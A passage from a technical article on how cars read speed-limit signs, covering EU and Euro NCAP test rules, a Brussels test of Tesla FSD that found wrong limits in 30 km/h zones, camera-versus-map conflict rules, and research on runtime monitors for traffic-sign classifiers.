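where *d*_correct is the distance driven with the right limit and *d*_total is the total distance that counts for the test. The car needs at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. If the score has stayed within 5% during the last 50 km, the testers may stop early, once they have driven more than 300 km.

On a 400 km drive, a car can therefore be wrong about the limit for 40 km and still pass. If 100 km of the route are urban, up to 20 of those 40 km can be in town. Testers must also check that the car adopts each limit at "a reasonable distance" from where that limit starts. But the regulation sets no minimum share of limit changes that the car must get right, and the score does not depend on how much a wrong limit differs from the right one.

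A separate test checks whether the system can recognise signs that are not on its map, such as temporary ones at roadworks. The testing body chooses at least three different numerical speed limit signs and places them along a public road or test track. The car must display the right number for every sign within two seconds of passing it. The signs are undamaged and uncovered, the car has a clear view for at least one second, and there is no blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. With only three signs, a car that misread one sign in ten would still pass about 73% of the time, assuming independent errors. Manufacturers must submit documents showing that the system handles the other signs in the EU's catalogue.

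The regulation also requires a warning light when an electrical fault or a problem such as a blocked sensor keeps the system from meeting its requirements. If the camera works normally but reads a 30 sign as 50, the car has no such failure to detect. The system can also signal that it has no reliable limit, in which case it may display an assumed limit only with a question mark beside it. If the system misreads a sign but treats the result as reliable, the wrong limit would appear without the question mark.

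These demands are modest because the European Commission regards speed assistance as a "best-effort" system and leaves responsibility with the driver. The regulation's introduction says that such systems should not need "self-driving levels of capability". It also gives a numerical roadside sign precedence over all other information in the car, but this rule does not settle what should happen if the camera misreads the sign. When an automated system takes over the driving, as in automated lane keeping, speed assistance may switch itself off. Passing the approval test is therefore no evidence that a car reads signs well enough to drive itself.

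### Euro NCAP's longer road test

Euro NCAP, an independent organisation that rates the safety of new cars, previously checked speed assistance on a 60-mile drive and a test track. According to Autocar, it rated speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5.

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has used a much longer drive. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) specifies at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries, with at least 10% of the distance at night. In each country, at least 60% of the driving is on highways and 5 to 10% is on urban roads. The tests therefore cover relatively few of the streets where a missed 30 limit would be most dangerous.

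Euro NCAP now scores both distance and events. The distance score must exceed 80%, a lower threshold than the EU's. For events, the protocol requires "> 80 -10%", which appears to mean 80% with a tolerance of ten percentage points. If so, the MG's 74.3% would have been enough, although its score on British roads may differ from its score on Euro NCAP's route. Al-Ani suggests a minimum of 90% for events, which only the BMW reached in Thatcham's test.

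The number of errors recorded also depends on what counts as an event. According to Auto Express, Thatcham recorded whether the car displayed the correct limit each time the limit changed. This method could miss an error when a car in a 30 zone misreads another 30 sign as 50, because the real limit has not changed. The error would count under Euro NCAP's protocol, which also treats any change on the car's display as an event. To be correct, the display must change within two seconds before or after the real limit does. At 20 km/h or less, a change within ten metres is also correct.

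### When the limit sets the cruise control

A wrong speed limit on the dashboard is mostly a nuisance, at least while the driver is paying attention. How a wrong limit affects the car depends on which function uses it.

| Function | Displayed limit is too high | Displayed limit is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The driver gets no warning when exceeding the real limit | The driver gets an unnecessary warning |
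| Speed limiter | The driver can exceed the real limit | The car resists or slows down |
| Intelligent adaptive cruise control | The car accelerates if traffic allows | The car slows down or warns the driver |

The EU requires either a warning or a speed control function that holds the car at or below the displayed limit. Neither makes the car accelerate. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows down for vehicles ahead. Intelligent adaptive cruise control adds speed sign information, using the displayed limit as a target and accelerating the car to reach it.

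Under Euro NCAP's protocol, the cruise control should adopt a new limit within five seconds or offer it to the driver to confirm, whichever the manufacturer chooses. If the new target is higher than the current speed, the car must start accelerating when traffic permits. If it is lower, the car must start slowing down or warn the driver within 30 seconds. Euro NCAP awards up to eight points for this cruise control and up to four for the accuracy of the displayed limits, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to connect the cruise control to the displayed limits.

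Thatcham warns that an implausible limit can cause harsh braking or acceleration in a car with this connection. If the display changed to 5 mph while the car was travelling at 70 mph on a motorway, the car would lose about 20 mph in three seconds, even at the EU's maximum deceleration of 3 m/s² for the speed control function. Checking each reading against a list of permitted limits would prevent this, but a car that misread a 30 sign as 50 in a village could still accelerate from 30 to 50 mph, because 50 is on the list.

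In both cases the driver can intervene. Under EU rules, pressing the accelerator harder must override the speed control function, and braking normally disengages cruise control. Drivers can also turn speed assistance off, though it comes back on when they next start the car. Al-Ani says many turn it off because of the wrong limits, but they then lose the correct ones too.

If the car asks for confirmation, the driver can compare the proposed limit with the roadside sign, a comparison that a check on the output alone cannot make. Without confirmation, the driver may notice the error only when the car changes speed. At a gentle 1.5 m/s², the car takes about six seconds to go from 30 to 50 mph, so a driver who brakes after two seconds will already be doing about 37 mph.

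## Comparing the camera with the map: the Brussels test of Tesla's driver assistance

A car can read a sign correctly and still use the wrong limit. The Belgian non-profit Johanna.be recorded this repeatedly in July 2026, when it tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in and around Brussels. FSD steers, accelerates, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and remains legally responsible. The testers covered about 400 km over three days, according to the Reuters story *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026).

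Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that FSD exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h road segments tested in the Brussels region. Its reported average speed of 44 km/h covers only the segments where it exceeded the limit, a detail missing from some news reports. On the same braking assumptions as before, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 44 km/h, compared with 13 metres from 30 km/h.

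According to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*, the car's screen often displayed the correct limit of 30 at first. A few seconds later, without passing another sign, the car displayed 50 and adjusted its speed to match. The driver saw a wrong limit in about 90% of the tested 30 km/h segments. If the percentage for speeding refers to the same segments, the car both displayed a wrong limit and sped in at least 45% of them. In at least 35%, it displayed a wrong limit but did not speed, perhaps because of traffic or red lights.

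The signs were legible. Autoblog.nl reports that on the same routes, a Citroën C3 with ordinary traffic sign recognition read every sign correctly and always displayed 30.

A runtime monitor attached to Tesla's sign reader would not have helped, because it would have correctly accepted the reading of 30. To catch this error, a monitor has to check the limit the car finally uses. It could, for example, raise an alert whenever the limit goes up but the camera has seen no new sign. That rule would have flagged the change from 30 to 50, but it would also cause false alarms wherever a limit ends without a sign.

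### Why the car displayed 50

Nobody has publicly established the cause. The car may have taken the 50 from an outdated map, or its software may have treated the 30 limit as having ended. A car that fell back on a national default would display 50, the usual limit in Belgian built-up areas, although Brussels made 30 its general limit in 2021. The testers could see the limit on the screen but not which part of the software had produced it.

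Johanna.be campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, and it published its findings shortly before an expected EU vote on the system. Its test was short and covered one region. However, the group published videos of some of the errors and praised FSD for behaving cautiously and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists. The evidence is enough to show that a correct reading can be lost later in the chain, but it is too limited to give a general error rate for FSD.

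FSD also made errors on Belgium's cycle streets, where the limit is 30 km/h and drivers may not overtake cyclists. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that FSD displayed the right limit on none of the six streets the group tested. The car may never have recognised what kind of street it was on. Time-restricted limits, such as those in school zones, cause another problem, because a car can read the number correctly and still be wrong about whether the limit applies at that hour. FSD struggled with these limits during a 100-day trial described by the University of Queensland (2026).

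### Speeding by design

A car driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone may have the wrong speed limit, or it may have the right one and be set to exceed it.

| Real limit | Limit the car uses | Speed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 44 | The car exceeds a limit it has identified correctly |
| 30 | 50 | 44 | The car keeps to a wrong limit |
| 30 | 50 | 56 | The car has a wrong limit and exceeds it |

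Tesla intends FSD to exceed the speed limit at times. In its application for EU approval, set out in its *Article 39* dashboard, Tesla requests an exemption so that FSD can match the surrounding traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". The testers in Brussels used the standard driving mode and had switched off the speed offset, a setting that lets the car drive faster than the limit. Deliberate speeding is therefore a less likely explanation, but still a possible one, because the exemption request concerns traffic conditions rather than a setting chosen by the driver.

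To support the request, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which FSD exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of what Tesla calls high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. These results cover only deliberate speeding. A car driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone that it mistakes for a 50 km/h zone is below the detected limit, so it would not be among the samples.

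Comparing the car's speed with the limit it uses reveals the speeding in the first and third rows of the table, but not in the second. The driver also gets the least help in the second case, because the screen shows the speed as legal.

### The authorities' response and the EU vote

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment on the test. Earlier in September, the company had released a study in which it said that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic.

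The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, which approved FSD in April 2026, said it would consider the findings as part of its monitoring, but that conclusions required "a thorough evaluation of all relevant information and context". RDW had defended the approval in June, before the Brussels test. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its own tests comprised more than 1,000 runs, and nearly 40,000 cars had since driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". However, incident counts don't measure how often the system uses the wrong speed limit, because most cars that drive at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone don't hit anyone. Tesla must now report to RDW every month instead of every year.

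Belgium began testing FSD only a month before the Flemish mobility minister approved it for the whole country, according to the news agency Belga. After the Johanna.be report, a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time and said the driver "remains 100% responsible". When the car displays 50 in a 30 zone, the driver therefore has to notice the roadside sign and trust it over the screen.

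The EU vote expected on 6 October did not take place. The draft agenda for that day's committee meeting listed only 25 minutes of discussion, according to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*. Approval requires 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Sweden and other countries have raised concerns about speeding, according to ecomento's *EU-Abstimmung über Teslas autonomes Fahren wurde verschoben* (2026). Germany's transport minister backed approval in October, and Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting states to 12, according to Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026). On 1 December the European Transport Safety Council wrote in its *Q&A* (2026) that a vote was possible on 15 December. By then the system had a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

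### The map check and its four outcomes

Many production cars compare the camera's reading with a map. The car determines its position by satellite navigation, matches it to a road and looks up the limit stored for that road. The map can also help when the camera misses a sign. If something covered the sign on the slip road, for example, the car can still apply the motorway limit because the map shows that it is on a motorway.

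In scene A of the earlier example, the camera misreads a 30 sign as 80. If the map has a limit of 30 for that street, the two sources disagree and the monitor can raise an alert. With two sources, there are four possible situations.

| Situation | Real limit | Camera | Map | Result of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 30 | 30 | Agreement |
| Camera wrong | 30 | 80 | 30 | Conflict |
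| Map wrong | 80 | 80 | 30 | Conflict |
| Both wrong | 30 | 80 | 80 | Agreement |

In the two middle rows, the monitor receives the same pair of values, 80 from the camera and 30 from the map. It can detect from these values that one source is wrong, but it needs further information to determine which one.

The camera can read a number correctly and still be wrong about the speed limit. For Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě?*, reporters rode through Prague with developers from Valeo, a French supplier of car parts. The system read a bent, faded 20 sign. Then the car passed a bus at a stop in the middle of the city, and the system mistook a sticker on the bus for a limit of 100. Hana Stolařová, who leads development of the sign reader at Valeo, could not explain the error at first. After she did some work on her laptop, the error did not recur on a second drive.

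Maps go wrong mostly because roads change. A temporary 50 sign at motorway roadworks may never appear on the map, and a new 30 zone appears only after the next update. With few exceptions, cars do not update these maps online, according to Auto.cz. Part of the Czech D3 motorway has a limit of 150 km/h, but a new Fiat Panda and a new Audi Q7 both ignored it because their data were out of date. Czech limits previously did not exceed 130 km/h, so the systems had no higher value to display. Checking a reading against a list of permitted limits can likewise reject a correct reading if the list is out of date.

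The camera and the map can conflict even when both are accurate. In the Czech Republic and Poland, a limit on a sign ends at the next junction, whereas in Germany and Austria it does not. A car in the Czech Republic may therefore keep the limit from the last sign when the map already has a different one for the next stretch. The car could use the map to detect that it has passed a junction, but carmakers do not ask for this function, Auto.cz reports.

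The comparison cannot reveal an error when both sources give the same wrong limit. For example, if a street's limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h, an outdated map still has 50, and the camera may misread the new sign as 50. The two errors can also share a cause. If a mapmaker collects limits with cameras and a similar sign-reading network, the survey vehicle and the car may misread the same sign in the same way. Several networks reading the same image can likewise make the same mistake. If both sources are wrong but give different limits, the monitor detects a conflict, but neither value is usable.

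### Four rules for settling a conflict

An invented example shows the drawbacks of the different rules. A car passes 10,000 signs. The camera misreads 1% of them, the map is wrong for 5%, and the errors are independent.

| | Map right | Map wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera right** | 9,405 | 495 |
| **Camera wrong** | 95 | 5 |

Suppose the camera and the map give the same wrong limit at one of the five signs where both are wrong. The monitor then detects 594 conflicts, including 99 of the camera's 100 errors. The camera was right in the other 495, so if the monitor rejected the camera's reading at every conflict, its false alarm rate would be 5% and its precision about 17%. If a shared cause put 20 of the camera's errors on the map as well, the monitor would miss at least 20 misreadings instead of one.

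Carmakers have to decide what the car does in these 594 cases. Assuming that half of each source's errors are too high and half too low, simple rules give these results:

| Rule | Wrong limits | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the camera | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Trust the map | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Take the lower limit | 300 | about 1 | about 299 |

Trusting the camera gives the fewest wrong limits here, but it corrects none of the camera's 100 errors, because the map helps only when the camera has no reading. A car that follows this rule handles roadworks well but also obeys the sticker on the bus. The rule is close to the EU's approval rules, which give precedence to roadside signs.

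Trusting the map would correct 95 of the 100 camera errors but introduce 495 new ones. This would be dangerous at roadworks, where the car would discard a correct reading of a temporary limit while people may be working beside the traffic. Trusting the map makes more sense for a car with a frequently updated map and a poor camera.

Taking the lower limit nearly eliminates the errors that make a car drive too fast. It also triples the number of wrong limits compared with trusting the camera, and almost all of them are too low. On a fast road, a limit that is too low can cause unexpected braking and a rear-end collision. In Brussels, if the car had a 30 from the camera and a 50 from another source, both this rule and trusting the camera would have kept the 30.

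The fourth rule is to weigh the sources by how reliable they are. Let *c* be the chance that the camera is wrong and *m* the chance that the map is wrong. If exactly one of them is right and their errors are independent, the odds that it is the camera are

odds = [(1 − *c*) × *m*] / [*c* × (1 − *m*)]

With *c* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.05, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the camera. As long as these rates stay fixed, the car will choose the camera every time, just as it would if it simply trusted the camera. The rule becomes useful when the rates vary and the car can detect the change. If heavy rain raises the camera's error rate to 20%, the odds become nearly 5 to 1 in favour of the map. However, developers need good estimates for each situation, because a wrong estimate can make the car choose the wrong source while the calculation appears to support that choice.

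A car could also ask the driver instead of choosing between the camera and the map. In the example, it would do so at about one sign in 17, and the camera would have been right in five out of six of those cases. Drivers who are asked this often may learn to confirm without looking.

Stolařová told Auto.cz that each carmaker decides whether its system gives more weight to the map or the camera. Two cars with the same camera and map can therefore display different speed limits on the same street and, with adaptive cruise control on, may drive at different speeds.

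## Monitors that ask whether a sign resembles the training data

Neural networks are usually most accurate on images similar to those they learned from, so a monitor can compare each new sign with the manufacturer's labelled training images and reject the reading if it differs too much from them. The monitor doesn't have to recognise the number on the sign. Unlike a map check, it also doesn't need a stored speed limit that is correct for the road, so it works on roads that no map covers.

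Researchers have tested two monitors of this kind on GTSRB. One checks which parts of the network become active, and the other compares the colours in the image. Either can catch a 30 sign misread as 80 only if the image differs from pictures of real 80 signs in a way that monitor measures.

### Recording which neurons are active

A neuron in a neural network is a small calculation that produces one number. In many networks, a function called ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used this cutoff to describe a layer of neurons as a string of ones and zeros, with 1 for each neuron whose value is above zero and 0 for the rest. They chose a layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to larger features of the image.

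To build the monitor, they ran the training images through the finished network once more. Whenever the network classified an image correctly, they stored the resulting pattern under that class. For a class *c*, the stored set is

*Z*₀(*c*) = {pattern of *x* : *x* is a training image of class *c* that the network classifies correctly}

A new image rarely produces exactly the same pattern as an old one, so the monitor also accepts patterns that are nearly the same. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. With an allowed distance of γ, the monitor accepts

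*Z*γ(*c*) = {all patterns within Hamming distance γ of a pattern in *Z*₀(*c*)}

On the road, the monitor compares the new pattern with the stored patterns for the class the network has chosen. Suppose a layer has six neurons and the stored patterns for "speed limit 80" include 110100. A new sign that the network reads as 80 produces 100100, which differs only in the second position. If no stored pattern matches exactly, the monitor raises an alarm when the allowed distance is 0 and accepts the reading when it is 1.

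At an allowed distance of 0, the monitor rejects many ordinary images, while at a very large distance it accepts everything. With 21 neurons, there are about 2.1 million possible patterns, and a distance of 3 makes the monitor accept 1,562 of them for each stored pattern. The researchers stored the sets as binary decision diagrams, a compact format that allows fast look-ups but becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. In a larger layer, they monitored only the neurons that most influenced the score of the class in question.

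### The result for the stop sign

The GTSRB network classified 99.98% of the training images and 96.73% of the validation images correctly. Cheng and colleagues built a monitor for one of the 43 classes, the stop sign, and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in the last layer before the output. The first three columns below show their results.

| Allowed distance | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are justified | Matching counts for 240 images |
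|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 79 alarms, 8 justified |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 36 alarms, 7 justified |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 17 alarms, 7 justified |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 11 alarms, 6 justified |

At distance 3, the monitor raised an alarm for 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. That precision is impressive, given that the network misclassified only about 3% of all images.

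The share of misclassifications that the monitor caught cannot be derived from these figures, because the network's error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 classes and the monitor covers only one. Dividing the justified alarms by that error rate gives 76% at distance 3, but an impossible 102% at distance 0. The figures do show that the monitor caught at most 75% of the misclassified images at distance 3, since justified alarms made up 2.50% of the images there and 3.33% at distance 0, which means at least 3.33% were misclassified.

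The paper reports only percentages, but all of them correspond to whole numbers of images if the monitor was tested on 240 images (or a multiple of 240). With 240 images, the 54.54% precision is six images out of eleven. Even if the images were independent, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%. They are probably not independent, because GTSRB has 30 pictures of each physical sign, so 240 images might show only eight physical stop signs.

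The researchers also tested the method on handwritten digits, apparently with a monitor for every class, so the detection rate can be calculated here. The network misclassified 1.19% of the digits. With an allowed distance of 0, the monitor raised an alarm for 7.66% of the images and caught about 69% of the errors. With an allowed distance of 2, it raised an alarm for only 0.6% of the images and caught about 16% of the errors, and two out of three alarms were still false.

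Cheng and colleagues argue that the method is easier to certify than a statistical estimate because every alarm guarantees that the pattern is further than the allowed distance from anything stored. However, this does not establish whether the sign was misread.

A confidently misread speed sign may well produce a familiar pattern of neuron activity. The raw score for "80" is a weighted sum of the values in the last layer before the output. A high score generally requires neurons with large positive weights for "80" to be active, as they are for a real 80 sign. A monitor that selects the most influential neurons therefore examines the ones that look normal. It may do better on low-confidence misreadings, where the pattern lies between those of the two classes.

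The alarms are also useful in aggregate, even though any single one may be wrong. If a fleet of cars starts reporting many unseen patterns, the roads probably no longer match the training data, and the developers may need to update the network.

### Comparing pixel values with SafeML

SafeML, the other method, measures how far the data a system encounters in use have drifted from its training data, without examining the network's inner layers. In the version described in *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022), the monitor collects a buffer of many samples and compares the whole buffer with the training data. The researchers calculated how large the buffer must be for the comparison to be reliable. They set the initial threshold by measuring how far misclassified test images lay from the training data.

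A buffer suits gradual changes such as the onset of winter. It is less useful for a single sign, because the car may pass the sign before the buffer is full. In the GTSRB test, the network was 99.73% accurate, which left too few errors for testing SafeML. Farhad and colleagues removed one class from its training and used those signs as unfamiliar ones, which lowered the accuracy to 97.5%. Many of the errors in their test therefore involved signs of a type the network had never learned, rather than confusion between two known speed limits.

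In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) applied SafeML to individual GTSRB images. They compared each image with the training images of the class the network had predicted, as a monitor on the road would have to do, since it would not know the true class.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to reshape one distribution into another:

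*W*(*P*, *Q*) = inf ∫ ‖*x* − *y*‖ dγ(*x*, *y*)

Here γ is a plan that assigns the values in *P* to the values in *Q*, and "inf" means taking the smallest average difference that any plan gives. For two equally long lists of brightness values, this is the average absolute difference between values in the same position after both lists are sorted. For example, the lists 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 are (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2 apart.

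A distance means little until the monitor knows what distances are normal. It therefore generates *B* comparison samples by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly at random from existing data, and counts how many of them lie at least as far from the training images as the new image does:

*p* = (1/*B*) × (number of samples *b* with *W*(*X*ᵦ, *X*train) ≥ *W*(*X*new, *X*train))

If four of 1,000 comparison samples are at least as far away, *p* is 0.004. The monitor does this separately for the red, green and blue values and then applies the following rule:

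reading is unreliable if min(*p*red, *p*green, *p*blue) ≤ 0.01

Under this equation, one unusual colour channel is enough for an alarm. The paper's next sentence instead says that all three channels must deviate, and it wrongly describes a *p*-value above 0.01 as significant. The sentence after that matches the equation again. *P*-values of 0.005, 0.2 and 0.3, for example, trigger an alarm under the equation but not if all three channels must deviate. If each channel's *p*-value falls below 0.01 for 1% of ordinary images, the equation produces false alarms for 1 to 3% of those images, depending on how closely the channels are related. Requiring all three channels to deviate would produce false alarms for at most 1%.

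A more basic concern is that the distance may not depend on the shapes in the image. The paper illustrates the comparison with histograms of pixel values for each colour, which record how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are. If the monitor compares only these histograms, rearranging a sign's pixels would not change the result. A 30 sign and an 80 sign in the same light have the same red ring, white disc and black digits, so their histograms should be very similar. The method can detect that an image is dark or washed out, and the misread sign shown in the paper, a 70 read as 60, is dark and partly hidden. The histograms provide much less evidence of an error when a well-lit 3 looks like an 8.

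### A 30 sign read as 80 in a platoon

Arshadizadeh and colleagues connected the monitor to a simulated platoon, a group of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven lead vehicle at a short distance. A Bayesian network combines the evidence. This is a diagram of linked variables in which each has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables directly before it. The probability of any complete combination is the product of the entries:

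*P*(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ) = *P*(*V*₁ | parents of *V*₁) × … × *P*(*V*ₙ | parents of *V*ₙ)

The last variable is the state of the system, which ranges from S0 ("fully safe") to S5 ("critical ML failure"). If S5 is the most probable state, the vehicle switches to a degraded form of adaptive cruise control.

One of the published cases is the misreading in scene A, a 30 sign read as 80. The vehicle is travelling at 40 km/h, which is 10 km/h too fast. Because the network outputs "80", the Bayesian network sets the speed limit to 80 and classifies the vehicle as within it. The distance to the vehicle ahead is safe and the sensor readings are consistent, so everything appears normal until SafeML compares the image with training images of 80 signs and raises an alarm. The alarm makes S5 the most probable state, at 54.08%.

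| Vehicle at 40 km/h | SafeML alarm | S0, fully safe | S5, critical ML failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sign read as 80 | Yes | 2.42% | 54.08% |
| 80 sign read as 80 | Yes | 2.42% | 54.08% |
| 70 sign read as 70 | No | 42.47% | 4.07% |

The first two rows are identical because the Bayesian network receives the same predicted limit and the same alarm in both cases, even though one reading is wrong and the other is correct. The 54.08% is the probability of a system state under the tables the developers put into the model, not the probability that the sign was misread.

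The researchers found that, without SafeML, correct and wrong readings led to the same state probabilities whenever the vehicle appeared to be within the limit, with S0 at 42.47%. A misread 30 sign for which SafeML raises no alarm would therefore look as safe as the correctly read 70 sign in the last row. The benefit of the arrangement depends on how often that happens, but the researchers mention "occasional false negatives" without counting them.

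### False alarms and the choice of a threshold

The experiments concentrated on images that the network had misclassified. A monitor that raised an alarm for every image would also have caught all of these, so a test also needs the false alarm rate on correctly read signs. Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not report that rate. Their results include two false alarms, both on an 80 sign read correctly, but a rate can't be calculated from a few selected examples.

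There is reason to expect a high false alarm rate. The researchers point out that the misread image had a narrow histogram, while the training images had a broad one. But a single photograph usually has a narrower range of brightness than hundreds of photographs taken in different weather, so the same test may also flag many correctly read signs as unusual.

The researchers consider a false alarm acceptable because the fallback is safe and does not disrupt the journey. This may be true of one alarm, but even if SafeML flagged only 1 to 3% of correct readings, 9,900 correct readings would cause roughly 100 to 300 unnecessary switches to the degraded mode.

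In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of adding a monitor on ordinary GTSRB images. They scored the classifier alone and then with each of three monitors, using a correlation coefficient that is 1 if every decision is right and 0 if the decisions are no better than chance.

| System | Score on ordinary GTSRB images |
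|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.96 |
| With a monitor of internal values | 0.64 |
| With a monitor that tries to reconstruct the image | 0.51 |
| With a monitor of adjusted confidence scores | 0.50 |

All three monitors made the system worse because they rejected far more correct readings than wrong ones. The best of them resembles the activation-pattern monitor, but it records the range of values each neuron took in training rather than whether the neuron was on or off. It raises an alarm when a value falls outside that range.

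The results varied widely on deliberately changed images. The reconstruction monitor detected heavy snow on road signs very well, scoring 0.81, but it scored −0.28 for heavy fog, which is worse than chance. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that, across 79 test sets, the monitors were "no more accurate than a random monitor". Their classifier was small and simple, and newer monitors may do better.

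The thresholds were part of the problem. In a test with Belgian signs as the unfamiliar images, the confidence monitor also flagged 99% of the familiar German signs. Its threshold came from ordinary training data, which is often all a developer has.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how to choose the threshold at which a monitor rejects an image, using 24 monitors on general image sets. A common method is to choose the threshold with the best F1 score, an average of precision and detection rate that is high only if both are. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold made the monitor reject every image.

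Tuning can produce a threshold that rejects every reading if the tuning set contains too many errors. Suppose developers collect difficult images until the network is wrong on 80% of the set. Rejecting everything then gives a precision of 80%, a detection rate of 100% and a high F1 score of 0.89. On the road, where perhaps 1% of readings are wrong, the same threshold would shut the function down. Dang and colleagues tried balancing the set, and they also tried a score that drops to zero if the monitor rejects every correct reading.

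Neither remedy provides examples of errors that nobody has foreseen. A developer can tune a monitor with pictures of snow and darkness and still not know whether its threshold suits a sign with a peeling surface. If the developer had pictures of peeling signs, training the network on them would make more sense.

### Unfamiliar images and misread images

Even a perfect test for unfamiliar images would not be a perfect test for misreadings. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish between images that resemble the training data and images that the network gets right. They call the second set the model's scope:

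scope of *f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = *T*(*x*)}

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's reading and *T*(*x*) is the correct one. The scope depends on the network. Two networks trained on the same images can make different mistakes, so they need different monitors, even though the same images count as unfamiliar for both.

One of their examples uses photographs of animals and vehicles. The network classified 93.7% of the original photographs correctly. When the researchers doubled the brightness, it still got 80.4% right. With 1,000 photographs of each kind, a monitor that recognised every brightened image would produce these results:

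| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original image, accepted** | 937 | 63 |
| **Brightened image, rejected** | 804 | 196 |

This monitor detects without error whether an input resembles the training data. Yet it misses 63 of the network's 259 errors, about a quarter, and 804 of its 1,000 alarms are false. For road signs, the false alarms correspond to snowy or faded signs that the network can still read, and the missed errors to clean signs in normal light that the network misreads.

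There is also no obvious point at which a monitor should start treating a sign as unfamiliar. Accuracy fell to 55.2% at three times the brightness and 37.9% at four times. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 test scenarios. When the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the network had never learned, every alarm was justified because the network could not have been right. But in most of these scenarios the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were only blurred or brightened. None of the scenarios used road signs, but one image set consisted of house numbers photographed from the street, which also require reading digits.

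In the same experiments, monitors ranked differently on detecting unfamiliar images than on detecting errors. A carmaker that chose a monitor for its ability to detect unfamiliar images might therefore get a worse one for detecting misread signs. *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Gasimov, 2026), a Karlsruhe thesis, describes a monitor that estimates how probable an image's pixels are. The same caution applies to its results, because Gasimov tested the monitor only on deliberately altered signs.

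A simple improvement is to leave the network's known mistakes out of the monitor's training. One network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. If the monitor treats those as examples of normal operation, it learns to accept similar errors. Leaving them out raised the average detection rate of one monitor from 75% to 77%, with precision unchanged at 68%. The activation-pattern monitor for the stop sign already did this by storing patterns only from correctly classified images.

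### Recent numbers from aircraft landing

The best recent measurements come from the runway detector of Dario and colleagues, which was wrong on 20.2% of its 2,212 synthetic test images. They combined three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the conditions the system was designed for. The second measures four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects extreme values. The third checks whether the network's internal values fall within the ranges recorded for correct detections.

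| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others and the error rate. The individual monitors have almost the same safety gain, but these columns show that their false alarm rates differ. The monitor of image properties catches 20% of the errors and rejects 19% of the correct results, so it performs barely better than rejecting one image in five at random. The monitor of internal values catches just as many errors with fewer than half the false alarms.

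If those rates carried over to a sign reader that is wrong 1% of the time, the monitor of internal values would catch about 20 of the 100 misreadings in 10,000 readings and raise about 820 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 42 would be correct. The rates may not carry over, because finding a runway is a different task from telling a 3 from an 8 on a road sign.

The researchers then degraded the images and tested the second and third monitors again.

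| Condition | Detector's error rate | Image properties: errors caught / correct results rejected | Internal values: errors caught / correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight blur | 24.6% | 30% / 35% | 22% / 11% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

In medium fog, the monitor that checks image properties rejected most of the errors but an even larger share of the correct results, because it detected the fog rather than the errors. Rejecting everything is reasonable under heavy noise, where four out of five results are wrong, but in medium fog nearly three out of four are still right.

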